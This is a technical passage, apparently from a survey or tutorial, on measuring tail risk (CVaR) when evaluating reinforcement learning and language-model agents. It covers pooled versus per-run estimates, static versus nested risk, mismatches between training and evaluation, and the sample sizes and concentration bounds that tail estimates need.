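where E_i is the mean over that run's episodes. The CVaR of run i is the largest value of G_i(y) over all y. If each run contributes equally to the pool, a mean over the pool is the average of the means over the runs. The pooled CVaR is therefore the largest value, over all y, of the average of the G_i(y). Whatever y is, each G_i(y) is at most the CVaR of run i, so their average is at most the average CVaR.

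Pooling uses one cut-off for all runs, while the per-run calculation uses a separate one for each. The two results are equal only if a single cut-off is best for every run. In the example at α = 0.1, the best cut-off for the good runs is 10, but at that value G is −190 for the bad runs, and the average is −90. The best shared cut-off is −10, where G is −10 for both good and bad runs.

An evaluator could also average each run's episodes first and then take the CVaR of those averages, as the grid does for training runs. This can't be worse than the pooled CVaR either, because good episodes cancel bad ones within each run. Here are all three calculations at α = 0.1 for three imaginary training methods:

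| What the method produces | Mean | CVaR of run averages | Average per-run CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run produces robot A | 16 | 16 | −20 | −20 |
| Half the runs always return 10, half always −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 96% of runs always return 20, 4% always −80 | 16 | −20 | 16 | −20 |

The methods in the top and bottom rows have the same overall distribution of returns, and so the same pooled CVaR, but they are very different in practice. If 4% of the robots fall on every delivery, the manufacturer can identify them with one test delivery per robot, scrap them and sell the rest. If every robot is a copy of A, testing robots and discarding some achieves nothing.

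The right CVaR to use depends on what happens after training. Someone who trains one agent and deploys it untested needs the pooled CVaR. Someone who trains ten and deploys the one that tests best needs that policy's CVaR, measured on fresh episodes, because the best of ten test scores is usually partly luck. A paper that compares training methods should give at least the pooled and the average per-run figures, since the gap between them shows how much of the tail comes from differences between runs. *CVaR-RMD* (2026), which searches automatically for optimization programs, similarly reports both the tail loss over problem instances and the loss of the worst search run.

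Few papers include enough training runs to estimate the tail across runs well. *CRAX* trained its baseline methods 20 times on eight tasks and measured how uncertain even the average final score was. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

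### Averages that leave out the worst quarter

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends replacing the usual mean or median across games with a different kind of average when there are few training runs. Training five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU-days, so most researchers can't add more runs. With so few, the mean and median are unreliable. The mean is sensitive to a few enormous scores. For example, two of the agents in the paper scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game, James Bond. The median is noisy, and it doesn't change even if an agent scores zero on nearly half of the games.

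Their alternative, the interquartile mean, pools the scores from every task and run, drops the lowest 25% and the highest 25%, and averages the rest. To test it, they trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median, which took about 25 runs to reliably detect that one method was 25% better than another and about 100 to detect a 10% difference.

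They pair it with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling:

1. For each task separately, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the new set of scores.
3. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Resampling training runs within each task keeps every task in every sample. In tests, the resulting confidence intervals were accurate with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. The procedure never resamples the tasks, so the intervals cover new training runs on the same games, not performance on new games.

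This approach suits comparisons of average performance, but not of tail risk. If the lowest quarter of the scores fell from 0 to −1,000, the interquartile mean wouldn't change. Information about the worst episodes is usually lost even before this step, because each score is already an average over episodes (100 in the Atari experiment). An evaluator could use each run's CVaR instead of its mean, which would reflect the bad episodes, but the interquartile mean would still discard the worst runs and tasks.

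Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which keep the tail by plotting the fraction of runs, across all tasks, that score above each value. On the Atari games, IQN seems better than Rainbow at scores of at least twice the human level, and worse below that. Chan and colleagues found that IQN was often the more reliable of the two. Both findings can hold because Chan and colleagues ranked variation within each game, while the low end of the profile consists largely of games that an agent plays badly every time.

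### Repeated attempts by language-model agents

Agents built on language models raise the same problem, since they may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested such agents on simulated customer service and introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which suits programming problems where a test can identify a correct answer.

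Two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts can differ in pass^3, the probability that three independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 is 0.8, because repeating a task never changes the result. If it has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 is 0.8³ = 0.512. These are the highest and lowest values possible for an agent with an 80% average.

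To estimate pass^k from n attempts at a task, c of them successful, Yao and colleagues calculate the fraction of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 0.4. This is below 0.512, the cube of the 0.8 success rate, but the estimates average to the right value over many tasks.

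In 2024, gpt-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. This drop is usually cited as a sign of inconsistency, since a perfectly consistent agent would have stayed at 61%. But if gpt-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so much of its failure was concentrated in particular tasks.

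An agent can have a high pass^k and a bad tail. In the worst fifth of tasks, the specialist succeeds 0% of the time and the gambler 80%, so CVaR across tasks ranks them in the opposite order from pass^3. CVaR over all attempts pooled is the same for both. A company that can send the tasks the specialist always fails to human staff should prefer the specialist, but a customer who has one of those tasks and no human to call would prefer the gambler.

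*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate to separate consistency from skill. The ratio is 1 for the specialist and 0.64 for the gambler.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, with 12 measures and 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. The study's measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The specialist scores 1 and the gambler scores 0.36. With only five attempts per task, however, chance agreement would raise the gambler's expected score to about 0.49, so the measure overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents.

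Even so, they found low outcome consistency in all the models. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But their separate safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity, with severity capped at 1. Their hypothetical agent would score 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes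 that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and such an average is misleading in that case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids composite scores and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin.

### Harm done while learning

Two agents can reach the same return and cost by the end of training but cause very different amounts of damage before then. In simulation, this damage wastes only computing time, but for a robot that learns on real stairs, it may be most of the harm the robot ever does.

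*CRAX* adds two measures of the path to its final results. Reward efficiency is the average return over the whole of training, divided by the best final return that any of the compared methods reached on the task. A method that learns early scores close to 1. Cumulative violation is the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget during training, as a fraction of the budget:

cumulative violation = (1/(d × T)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, with t running from 0 to T,

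where d is the budget, T is the length of training and C(t) is the mean episodic cost at time t. With a budget of 25, an agent that has a cost of 75 for the first quarter of training and 20 from then on scores 0.5.

The researchers compared four cost-constrained methods on eight tasks, with ten training runs each. The ranking by reward efficiency differed from the ranking by final reward. P3O, which increases its cost penalty while the agent is over budget, learned fastest, with an average efficiency of 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run without speeding, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. PPOLag, a standard Lagrangian method, and PPOPID, a version designed to adjust the penalty more smoothly, had efficiencies of 0.51 and 0.48 and finished with similar results. But PPOPID violated the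 budget less than PPOLag on every task where either method exceeded it.

On the humanoid speed task, all four methods were within budget at the end of training, but only FOCOPS, which limits how much each update can change the policy, stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS also barely learned to run. An agent can avoid violations by doing little of the task, like the robot that stays on its charger, so cumulative violation should be reported alongside reward efficiency.

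Cumulative violation also does not measure the episode tail, because C(t) is a mean. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy is within budget on average but has a cost CVaR of four times the budget. An agent that followed this policy throughout training would still get the best possible score, 0. Replacing C(t) with the CVaR of cost at each check would fix this, but would require many more test episodes per check.

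## Whether an agent is scored on the risk it was trained to reduce

One researcher may apply CVaR at α = 0.1 to the return of a whole episode, while another applies it again at every step. These are different objectives, so an agent trained on one and scored on the other can look as if it failed to learn, even though it learned what it was trained to do.

### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the total return of an episode. Nested risk, which many papers call dynamic risk, applies the measure at every step, working backwards from the end. At the last step the measure is applied to the final reward, and at each earlier step to the reward at that step plus the nested value of the next state.

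Suppose the delivery robot has to cross two slippery patches, and it loses 10 points on each one independently with probability 0.1. The total is 0 with probability 0.81, −10 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01.

- **Static CVaR at 0.1.** The worst 10% of episodes consists of 0.01 at −20 and 0.09 at −10, so the CVaR is (−0.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = −11.
- **Nested CVaR at 0.1.** Just before the second patch, the worst 10% of outcomes is a loss of 10, so that position is worth −10. Before the first patch, the worst 10% is a loss of 10 followed by a position worth −10, which gives −20.

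The nested CVaR is the return when the agent slips on both patches, which happens in 1% of episodes. The difference between the nested and static CVaR grows with the length of the episode. With ten patches, the static CVaR is about −28.5 and the nested CVaR is −100, the return when the agent slips on all ten, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) accordingly describes nested risk as potentially much more conservative and harder to interpret. But Lim and Malik (2022) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a robot earns 20 for a delivery and −80 for a fall. It always falls when the floor is wet, which is 5% of the time, and on 5% of trips when the floor is dry. Its static CVaR at 0.1 is −77.5, because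 nearly all of the worst tenth of trips are falls. The nested calculation first averages the dry-floor falls with successful deliveries, and arrives at −55.

Now give the robot with two slippery patches a way round them that always costs 15 points.

| Agent | Choice | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Cross the patches | −2 | −11 | −20 |
| Trained on static CVaR | Cross the patches | −2 | −11 | −20 |
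| Trained on nested CVaR | Go round | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The agent trained on nested CVaR made the best possible choice for that objective, but it does worse than the risk-neutral baseline on both mean return and static CVaR. A reader would probably conclude from those two scores that its training had failed.

An evaluator can't compute nested CVaR from a list of test returns alone, because nested CVaR also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If a single draw at the start decided the robot's total, with the same probabilities as before, the nested CVaR would be −11 instead of −20. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with identical return distributions and a static CVaR of 0.41 each, but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the evaluator generally has to estimate nested CVaR by restarting the simulator many times from the states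 the agent reaches along the way.

Nested risk is attractive mainly because it makes planning simpler. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and a plan that is best at the start is still best halfway through. Neither is generally true of static CVaR.

### When past reward should change the next action

Under static CVaR, the reward an agent has already collected can change which action is best next, whereas a risk-neutral agent can ignore that reward because it adds the same amount to the mean of every option.

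Suppose a robot receives a 10-point tip on 95% of its trips and no tip on the rest. It then reaches the stairs and has to choose between robot A's shortcut, which earns 20 points but has a 4% chance of scoring −80 instead, and robot B's long route, which always earns 12.

| Route after a tip | Route after no tip | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 21.5 | 17 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 25.5 | −15 |
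| Long | Shortcut | 21.7 | 19 |
| Shortcut | Long | 25.3 | −17 |

The best policy for CVaR takes the shortcut only after missing the tip. Trips without a tip are in the worst 10% on either route, so only their average matters, and it is higher on the shortcut (16 against 12). After a tip, the long route gives a safe 22, while a fall would add a return of −70 to the tail. A robot that sees only its location can't tell whether it got the tip, and the best CVaR it can reach is 17.

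Lim and Malik's intuition is that an agent can instead take more risk once it has collected enough reward. If the tip is 100 points and arrives half the time, the robot can take the shortcut after a tip without lowering its CVaR of 12, because even a fall leaves it with 20.

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding the running total (the "stock" of the first section) to the state solves this for static CVaR. For a fixed target y in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below y, and for that it needs its current state and its remaining distance from the target. An outer search then finds the best y.

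In this design, the agent receives no learning signal until the episode ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. With a target of 20 and no discounting, a first reward of 15 counts in full, a second reward of 15 counts for only 5, and later gains count for nothing. The method learns a policy for every starting target in one run, so it covers all risk levels.

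They also note that most CVaR policy-gradient methods search only for policies that depend on the current state. This is a separate problem from "blindness to success", the methods' neglect of good episodes. If only one of two CVaR agents has access to the running total, a comparison between them tests that extra input as well as the training methods. The evaluator also has to supply the running total during testing, or the agent tested will not be the one that was trained.

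### A dynamic program that overestimates CVaR

Dynamic programming finds good policies by working backwards, calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic program for static CVaR that adds a current risk level to the state instead of a running total. The risk level was attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any number. The method also seemed to give the best policy for every starting risk level at once, and many later papers built on it.

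It does not always find the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample at α = 0.5. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it always receives 10. In state 1 it can take a safe action that returns 0, or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

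With the safe action, every episode in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of returns of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program calculates 4.

The error is easiest to see with the opponent from the section on risk measures, who changes probabilities to make the mean as low as possible. At α = 0.5 the opponent can at most double each probability, so it can give state 1 any probability w from 0 to 1. The mean it can then force is:

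- 10 − 10w if the agent plays safe;
- the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50 if the agent gambles.

A real agent has to fix its policy before the opponent chooses w. The opponent answers the safe action with w = 1, for a mean of 0, and the gamble with w = 0.4, for a mean of −14. The dynamic program reverses this order, so the agent chooses after seeing w. The opponent's best choice is then w = 0.6, where both actions give 4. Dividing the risk level more finely doesn't help, because the error comes from the order of the choices.

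Hau and colleagues also showed that the same decomposition correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years. The error doesn't affect methods that track the running total, and a similar dynamic program for the quantile works.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define the CVaR evaluation gap as the CVaR that the dynamic program calculates for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. They prove that the gap is never negative, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In the counterexample, the two actions tie at w = 0.6. The gap is 4 if the program picks the safe action and 18 if it picks the gamble.

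They also prove that one policy may not work for every risk level. In their example, the agent reaches a state with three available actions. Its current risk level on arrival is 0.5 whether it started at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, but each starting level requires a different action. A policy that sees only the state and the current risk level can't choose the right action in all three cases. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. If an evaluator draws a curve of return against risk by changing the risk level of one such agent, the points may be worse than the method could achieve with separate training.

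### Distributional agents that miss their objective

A simple way to make a distributional agent risk-averse is to have it pick, in every state, the action whose future return has the highest CVaR. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this procedure is not guaranteed to maximise the static CVaR of the whole episode.

Their smallest example has two steps. At each one, the agent can take a certain loss of 5 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Gambling twice gives 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The static CVaR at 0.1 is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. (The paper prints 7.9, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

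At the second step, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of −10, so the agent prefers to lose 5. At the first step, it therefore compares gambling and then losing 5, which has a CVaR of −15, with losing 5 twice, which gives a certain −10. It chooses to lose 5 twice. A risk-neutral agent would gamble twice, with a mean of 178 and a CVaR of 79, both far better than the supposedly risk-averse agent's −10.

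The agent's choice happens to be optimal for nested CVaR in this case, but not in general, because the method applies CVaR to the full distribution of future return, not to nested values. Lim and Malik construct one problem where the method fails to find the nested optimum and another where it fails to find the static one. In the second problem, with a 20% chance of a bad outcome at each of two steps and α = 0.1, the method chooses a small guaranteed reward, such as 0.01, when a CVaR of 0.6 is available.

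Zhou and colleagues also tested trained agents. In a small grid world, blue squares always gave 20 points, while yellow squares gave 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. IQN, the distributional method from the previous section, settled on the blue squares and ended up with a negative return. A modified method from Lim and Malik did slightly better. Zhou and colleagues' method, which uses the whole history, found a route with a much higher CVaR. In a version of Mountain Car, a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, their method beat its baseline clearly when the random penalties were large and by less when they were small.

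The researchers designed both tasks to expose the problem, so the results are weak evidence about how much it matters on ordinary benchmarks. The proof does not depend on those tasks, however, and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) repeats the warning that applying a fixed risk measure at each step does not necessarily optimise either static or dynamic risk.

### Static and nested entropic values

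Unlike CVaR, the entropic measure has equal static and nested values when rewards are not discounted. With discounting, the two values differ because later rewards are smaller when seen from the start of the episode. Jonnalagadda and colleagues explain that an exact calculation of the static value has to shrink the risk parameter β along with the rewards, to β × γ^t at step t, where γ is the discount factor. The nested version keeps β fixed, so a risk-averse agent remains just as averse to risks far in the future.

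For example, suppose robot A's outcome arrives one step late and γ = 0.9. At β = −0.05, the static value is −12.3 and the nested value is −16.8.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the difference is at most

|β| × γ × S² / (8 × (1 − γ²)),

where S is the difference between the highest and lowest nested values of any two states. For a risk-averse agent, the nested value is never above the static one, so the error is on the cautious side. If transitions are deterministic, the two are equal.

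The bound is more useful when S is small. With β = −0.01, γ = 0.99 and S = 10, the difference is at most 6.2 points. If S is unknown, they replace it with its largest possible value, the range of the one-step reward divided by 1 − γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then becomes 622, although the discounted return itself can't exceed 100. At γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives a much more informative bound of 0.59, when the return can be at most 10.

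### Less visible mismatches

Training agents on discounted returns but scoring them on undiscounted returns can reverse their ranking. Suppose a robot earns 20 points at once by carrying too much, with a 4% chance of a 100-point accident 200 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the accident counts for only 13.4 points in training. The robot's discounted CVaR at 0.1 is 14.6, which beats a safe policy that earns 12 points at once, but its undiscounted CVaR is −20. A training method that perfectly optimised discounted CVaR would therefore choose the policy that scores worse in the test.

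Jonnalagadda and colleagues train agents on a nested entropic value but score the agents' share portfolios on return, return relative to volatility, and maximum drawdown. Maximum drawdown was 23.1% at β = −0.01, 13.4% at β = −0.05 and 24.9% at β = −0.10. Greater risk aversion in training did not steadily reduce maximum drawdown, and the training objective does not imply that it should.

**Predicted and realised values.** An agent's critic, which predicts future return, may give a CVaR that the policy doesn't achieve, as the evaluation gap shows. The critic can also favour the wrong kind of policy. Jonnalagadda and colleagues approximate the entropic value because the exact one is hard to learn. According to their analysis, once the critic's model of the transitions is exact, it learns an ordinary average plus a term for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next state is. For a risk-averse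 agent, this term becomes a bonus for unpredictability when converted back into reward units. Ignoring discounting, this critic would value robot A at about 19.4 at β = −0.05, above B's 12, although A's true entropic value is −18.6.

This may also explain why, in a grid world with a cliff, the risk-averse agents took longer and more variable routes (17.0 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1.63) than the risk-seeking agents, which always took 15 steps. An agent that gets a bonus for moving unpredictably benefits from staying away from a cliff. The researchers did not test this explanation.

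**Random actions.** Many agents sample actions at random during training, but evaluators often test them with the most likely action in each state. If robot A falls only because it takes a random step on the stairs 4% of the time, this test removes every fall and raises its CVaR at 0.1 from −20 to 20. That score is correct if the robot will also act deterministically in use, and badly misleading otherwise.

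### What to report

Readers can spot most of these mismatches if a paper describes the training objective and the test score side by side. Here is an invented example:

| | Training | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Return | Return |
| Risk measure | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
| Applied | At every step | Once per episode |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | None |
| Agent's input | Current state | Current state |
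| Actions | Sampled | Most likely action |
| Source of the value | Critic's prediction | Returns in test episodes |

A paper that said only "we train and evaluate with CVaR at 0.1" would omit four differences between training and evaluation. The two apply the risk measure at different times, discount differently, and choose actions differently, and training uses a predicted value while evaluation uses an observed result.

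Where possible, the evaluator should also score every agent, including the risk-neutral baseline, on each objective used to train any of them. If an agent beats the baseline on its own training objective but loses to it on the common score, its designers chose an objective that doesn't match the test. If it loses on its own objective too, the problem is probably the training method.

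## How many episodes a tail estimate needs

Even when an agent is trained on the same objective it is scored on, the evaluator has to estimate the score from a finite number of episodes. Most episodes contain little information about the tail, so estimating CVaR takes more episodes than estimating the mean, sometimes a hundred times as many.

### The estimator and its standard error

The plain estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst αn returns in n test episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, y − (1/α) × (average shortfall below y), gives the same number at its maximum, where y is the sample quantile. Near that maximum the formula changes very little with y, so a small error in the quantile hardly matters. If q is the true quantile, the estimate is therefore close to q − (1/α) × (average shortfall below q). The only random part is an ordinary average over n episodes, which gives

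variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ Var[max(q − R, 0)] / (α² × n).

Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove that the error approaches a normal distribution with this variance as n grows. Their proof assumes that the distribution has no jump or gap at the quantile and that the bad tail has a finite variance.

Policy A, the robot that falls on the stairs one time in 25, has a shortfall of 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise none. The variance of this shortfall is 384, the same as the variance of A's returns. With 100 episodes, the standard error is √(384/100), or about 2, for the mean, and √(384/(0.01 × 100)), or about 20, for CVaR at 0.1. Estimating CVaR as precisely as 100 episodes estimate the mean takes 10,000 episodes, or 200 days of testing for a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day.

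A is an extreme case because all of its variance comes from the falls. If returns follow a normal distribution, the CVaR at 0.1 needs only about 3.7 times as many episodes as the mean. But tail risk matters most for agents with rare, severe failures, and these agents are much closer to A.

A tempting shortcut is to take the standard deviation of the ten worst returns and divide it by √10. If A falls four times in 100 episodes, this gives about 16 instead of 20. The shortcut treats the edge of the tail as known, which, as *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns, understates the error. The full variance has two parts:

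(variance within the tail + (1 − α) × (q − CVaR)²) / (αn).

For A these are 2,400 and 1,440, and the shortcut omits the 1,440.

### Why small samples make agents look safer

With 20 episodes, the tail at α = 0.1 is the two worst returns, so only three estimates are possible for A:

| Falls in 20 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 20 |
| One | 37% | −30 |
| Two or more | 19% | −80 |

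The true value is −20, but the average estimate is about −17.4. With ten episodes the average estimate is −13.5, and with 100 the bias is only 0.03 points.

The estimate is biased upwards for any policy, because the estimator chooses the y that gives the largest value on the sample. Setting y to the true quantile would give the right estimate on average, but the chosen y always gives a value at least as large, so the average estimate can't be below the true CVaR. For costs, the formula takes a minimum instead, so the estimated CVaR is too low on average. Both errors make the agent look safer than it is. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that the estimator is nevertheless consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as episodes accumulate.

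Zwingmann and Holzmann measured the bias by drawing 5,000 samples from each of two invented distributions. In samples of 100 observations, the bias was about a tenth of the standard error for one distribution and a third for the other. A smoothed version of the estimator had a larger bias and about the same spread.

The tail estimate's skew matters more than its bias. In the table, a robot that sometimes falls down the stairs will most likely have no falls in its evaluation episodes.

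### Where the normal approximation fails

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 episodes of A, each fall lowers the estimated CVaR by 10 points, so a sample with one fall gives an estimate of 10 and an interval from −9.5 to 29.5. The interval misses the true CVaR of −20 and extends above 20, the highest return A can earn. A sample with no falls gives an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 20.

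These two cases make up 8.7% of samples. A sound 95% interval should be entirely too optimistic only about 2.5% of the time.

A bootstrap over the test episodes doesn't solve this problem, because resampling can't add failures that the evaluator never observed. With one fall in 100 episodes, the middle 95% of the resampled CVaRs run from −10 to 20, which still excludes the true CVaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann report that the bootstrap does seem to work for CVaR in large samples, even in awkward cases where it fails for the quantile.

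A's 0.1 quantile lies on a jump in the return distribution, because 96% of its episodes return exactly 20. This violates the theorem's assumptions but does no harm in large samples, because the sample quantile is almost always exactly 20.

The harmful case is an α exactly at the edge of a jump. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy is such a case at α = 0.1, because it has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and no cost otherwise. Its true cost CVaR is 100. If the ten costly episodes in their example reflect a true rate of 10%, a new set of 100 episodes contains fewer than ten costly ones 45% of the time, and the estimate is then too low. The average estimate from 100 episodes is about 88. The estimate can never be too high, however many episodes the evaluator runs, because no episode costs more than 100.

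### Guarantees for bounded returns

Concentration bounds are formulas that limit the error at any sample size without a normal approximation, but the evaluator must know how bad an episode could be.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give one in a form that is easy to interpret. For returns, it works as follows:

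1. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the limit is wrong, and calculate ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample understates the fraction of episodes below any given return by at most ε.
2. Assume the worst, by moving a fraction ε of the episodes from the top of the distribution to the lowest possible return.
3. Calculate the CVaR of this altered distribution. This is the lower limit, (1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at level α − ε) + (ε/α) × (lowest possible return).

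Suppose A falls 40 times in 1,000 episodes, the lowest possible return is −80, and δ = 0.05. Then ε is 0.0387. The worst tenth now contains 0.0787 of probability at −80 (the observed 0.04 plus 0.0387 as a precaution) and 0.0213 at 20. The CVaR is at least (0.0787 × (−80) + 0.0213 × 20)/0.1, or about −59. Subtracting ε from the observed 0.04 instead of adding it gives an upper limit of about 19.

Here are both kinds of 90% interval for A's CVaR at 0.1, if exactly 4% of the test episodes contain falls:

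| Episodes | Normal approximation | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −52 to 12 | −80 to 20 |
| 1,000 | −30 to −10 | −59 to 19 |
| 10,000 | −23 to −17 | −32 to −8 |
| 100,000 | −21 to −19 | −24 to −16 |

With 100 episodes, the guaranteed interval covers every return that A can produce. With fewer than 150 episodes, the lower limit at this confidence level is the lowest possible return, whatever the data. Even 1,000 episodes aren't enough to show that A has a worse CVaR than B, because B's CVaR of 12 lies inside the interval for A.

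Pariente and Indelman show that their bound includes an earlier one by Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) as a special case. The best-known alternative is Brown's (2007), which requires a continuous distribution with known limits at both ends. For returns, Brown's bound states that the true CVaR is unlikely to be further below the estimate than

(highest − lowest possible return) × √(5 × ln(3/δ)/(αn)).

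(Brown wrote separate formulas for overestimates and underestimates of cost. They change places for returns, so copying them unchanged puts each limit on the wrong side.)

Neither bound is always better. At α = 0.1 with 1,000 episodes and a range of 100 points, Brown's margin is 45 points, against 39 for the other bound in the example above. At α = 0.01 with 10,000 episodes, Brown's margin is again 45 points, while the other bound gives only the lowest possible return. As Thomas (2020) explains in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Brown's margin grows with 1/√α as α shrinks, while the other bound's margin grows with 1/α.

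Thomas also corrects the original paper's claim that the upper limit on cost CVaR does not depend on the highest possible cost. It does, so for returns, the guaranteed CVaR depends on the assumed lowest return. For example, robot B returns 12 in all of 1,000 test episodes. If the evaluator assumes that no episode can return less than −80, B's guaranteed CVaR is −24. With the same data and an assumed minimum of −1,000, it is −380.

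An evaluator needs fewer episodes if they know that a fall is the only thing that can go wrong and that it always gives a return of −80. The only unknown is then how often falls happen. Four falls in 100 episodes give an exact 95% interval for that rate of about 1.1% to 9.9%, which puts the CVaR between −79 and 9. This interval is wide, but it just excludes B's CVaR of 12, which the general bound couldn't do even with 1,000 episodes.

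### Returns with no known minimum

If there is no lowest possible return, the evaluator has to assume something else about the tail. Suppose B has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that scores −10 million. Its CVaR at 0.1 is then −88 instead of 12, but there is a 99% chance that 10,000 test episodes will include no accident.

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, prove a general version of this. If the distributions are unrestricted, a procedure that identifies the option with the best CVaR at a fixed confidence level needs an infinite number of samples on average. The quantile doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how severe the outcomes beyond it are. To make the CVaR problem solvable, they assume a limit on the average of |X|^(1+ε), where X is the outcome and ε is a small positive number, but they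 acknowledge that this limit is hard to infer from the data.

Other bounds assume that extreme outcomes become rare quickly. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers outcomes whose tails are about as light as those of a normal or exponential distribution. Its bound is hard to use for a safety claim because it includes constants that depend on the unknown density near the quantile. It also limits only the chance that the estimated cost CVaR is too high, while an evaluator usually worries more that the estimate is too low.

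In *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020) reduce the problem to estimating an ordinary mean and obtain sharper bounds with explicit constants. For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses a truncated estimator and assumes a bounded moment, much as Agrawal and colleagues do.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory instead extrapolates from moderately bad episodes to worse ones. It relies on a theorem that, for most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

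Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, use the theorem to estimate the CVaR of cost. The method picks a threshold u, fits σ and ξ to the excesses above it, and calculates

q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(α/p)^(−ξ) − 1],

CVaR ≈ q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ),

where p is the fraction of episodes above the threshold and q is the cost quantile.

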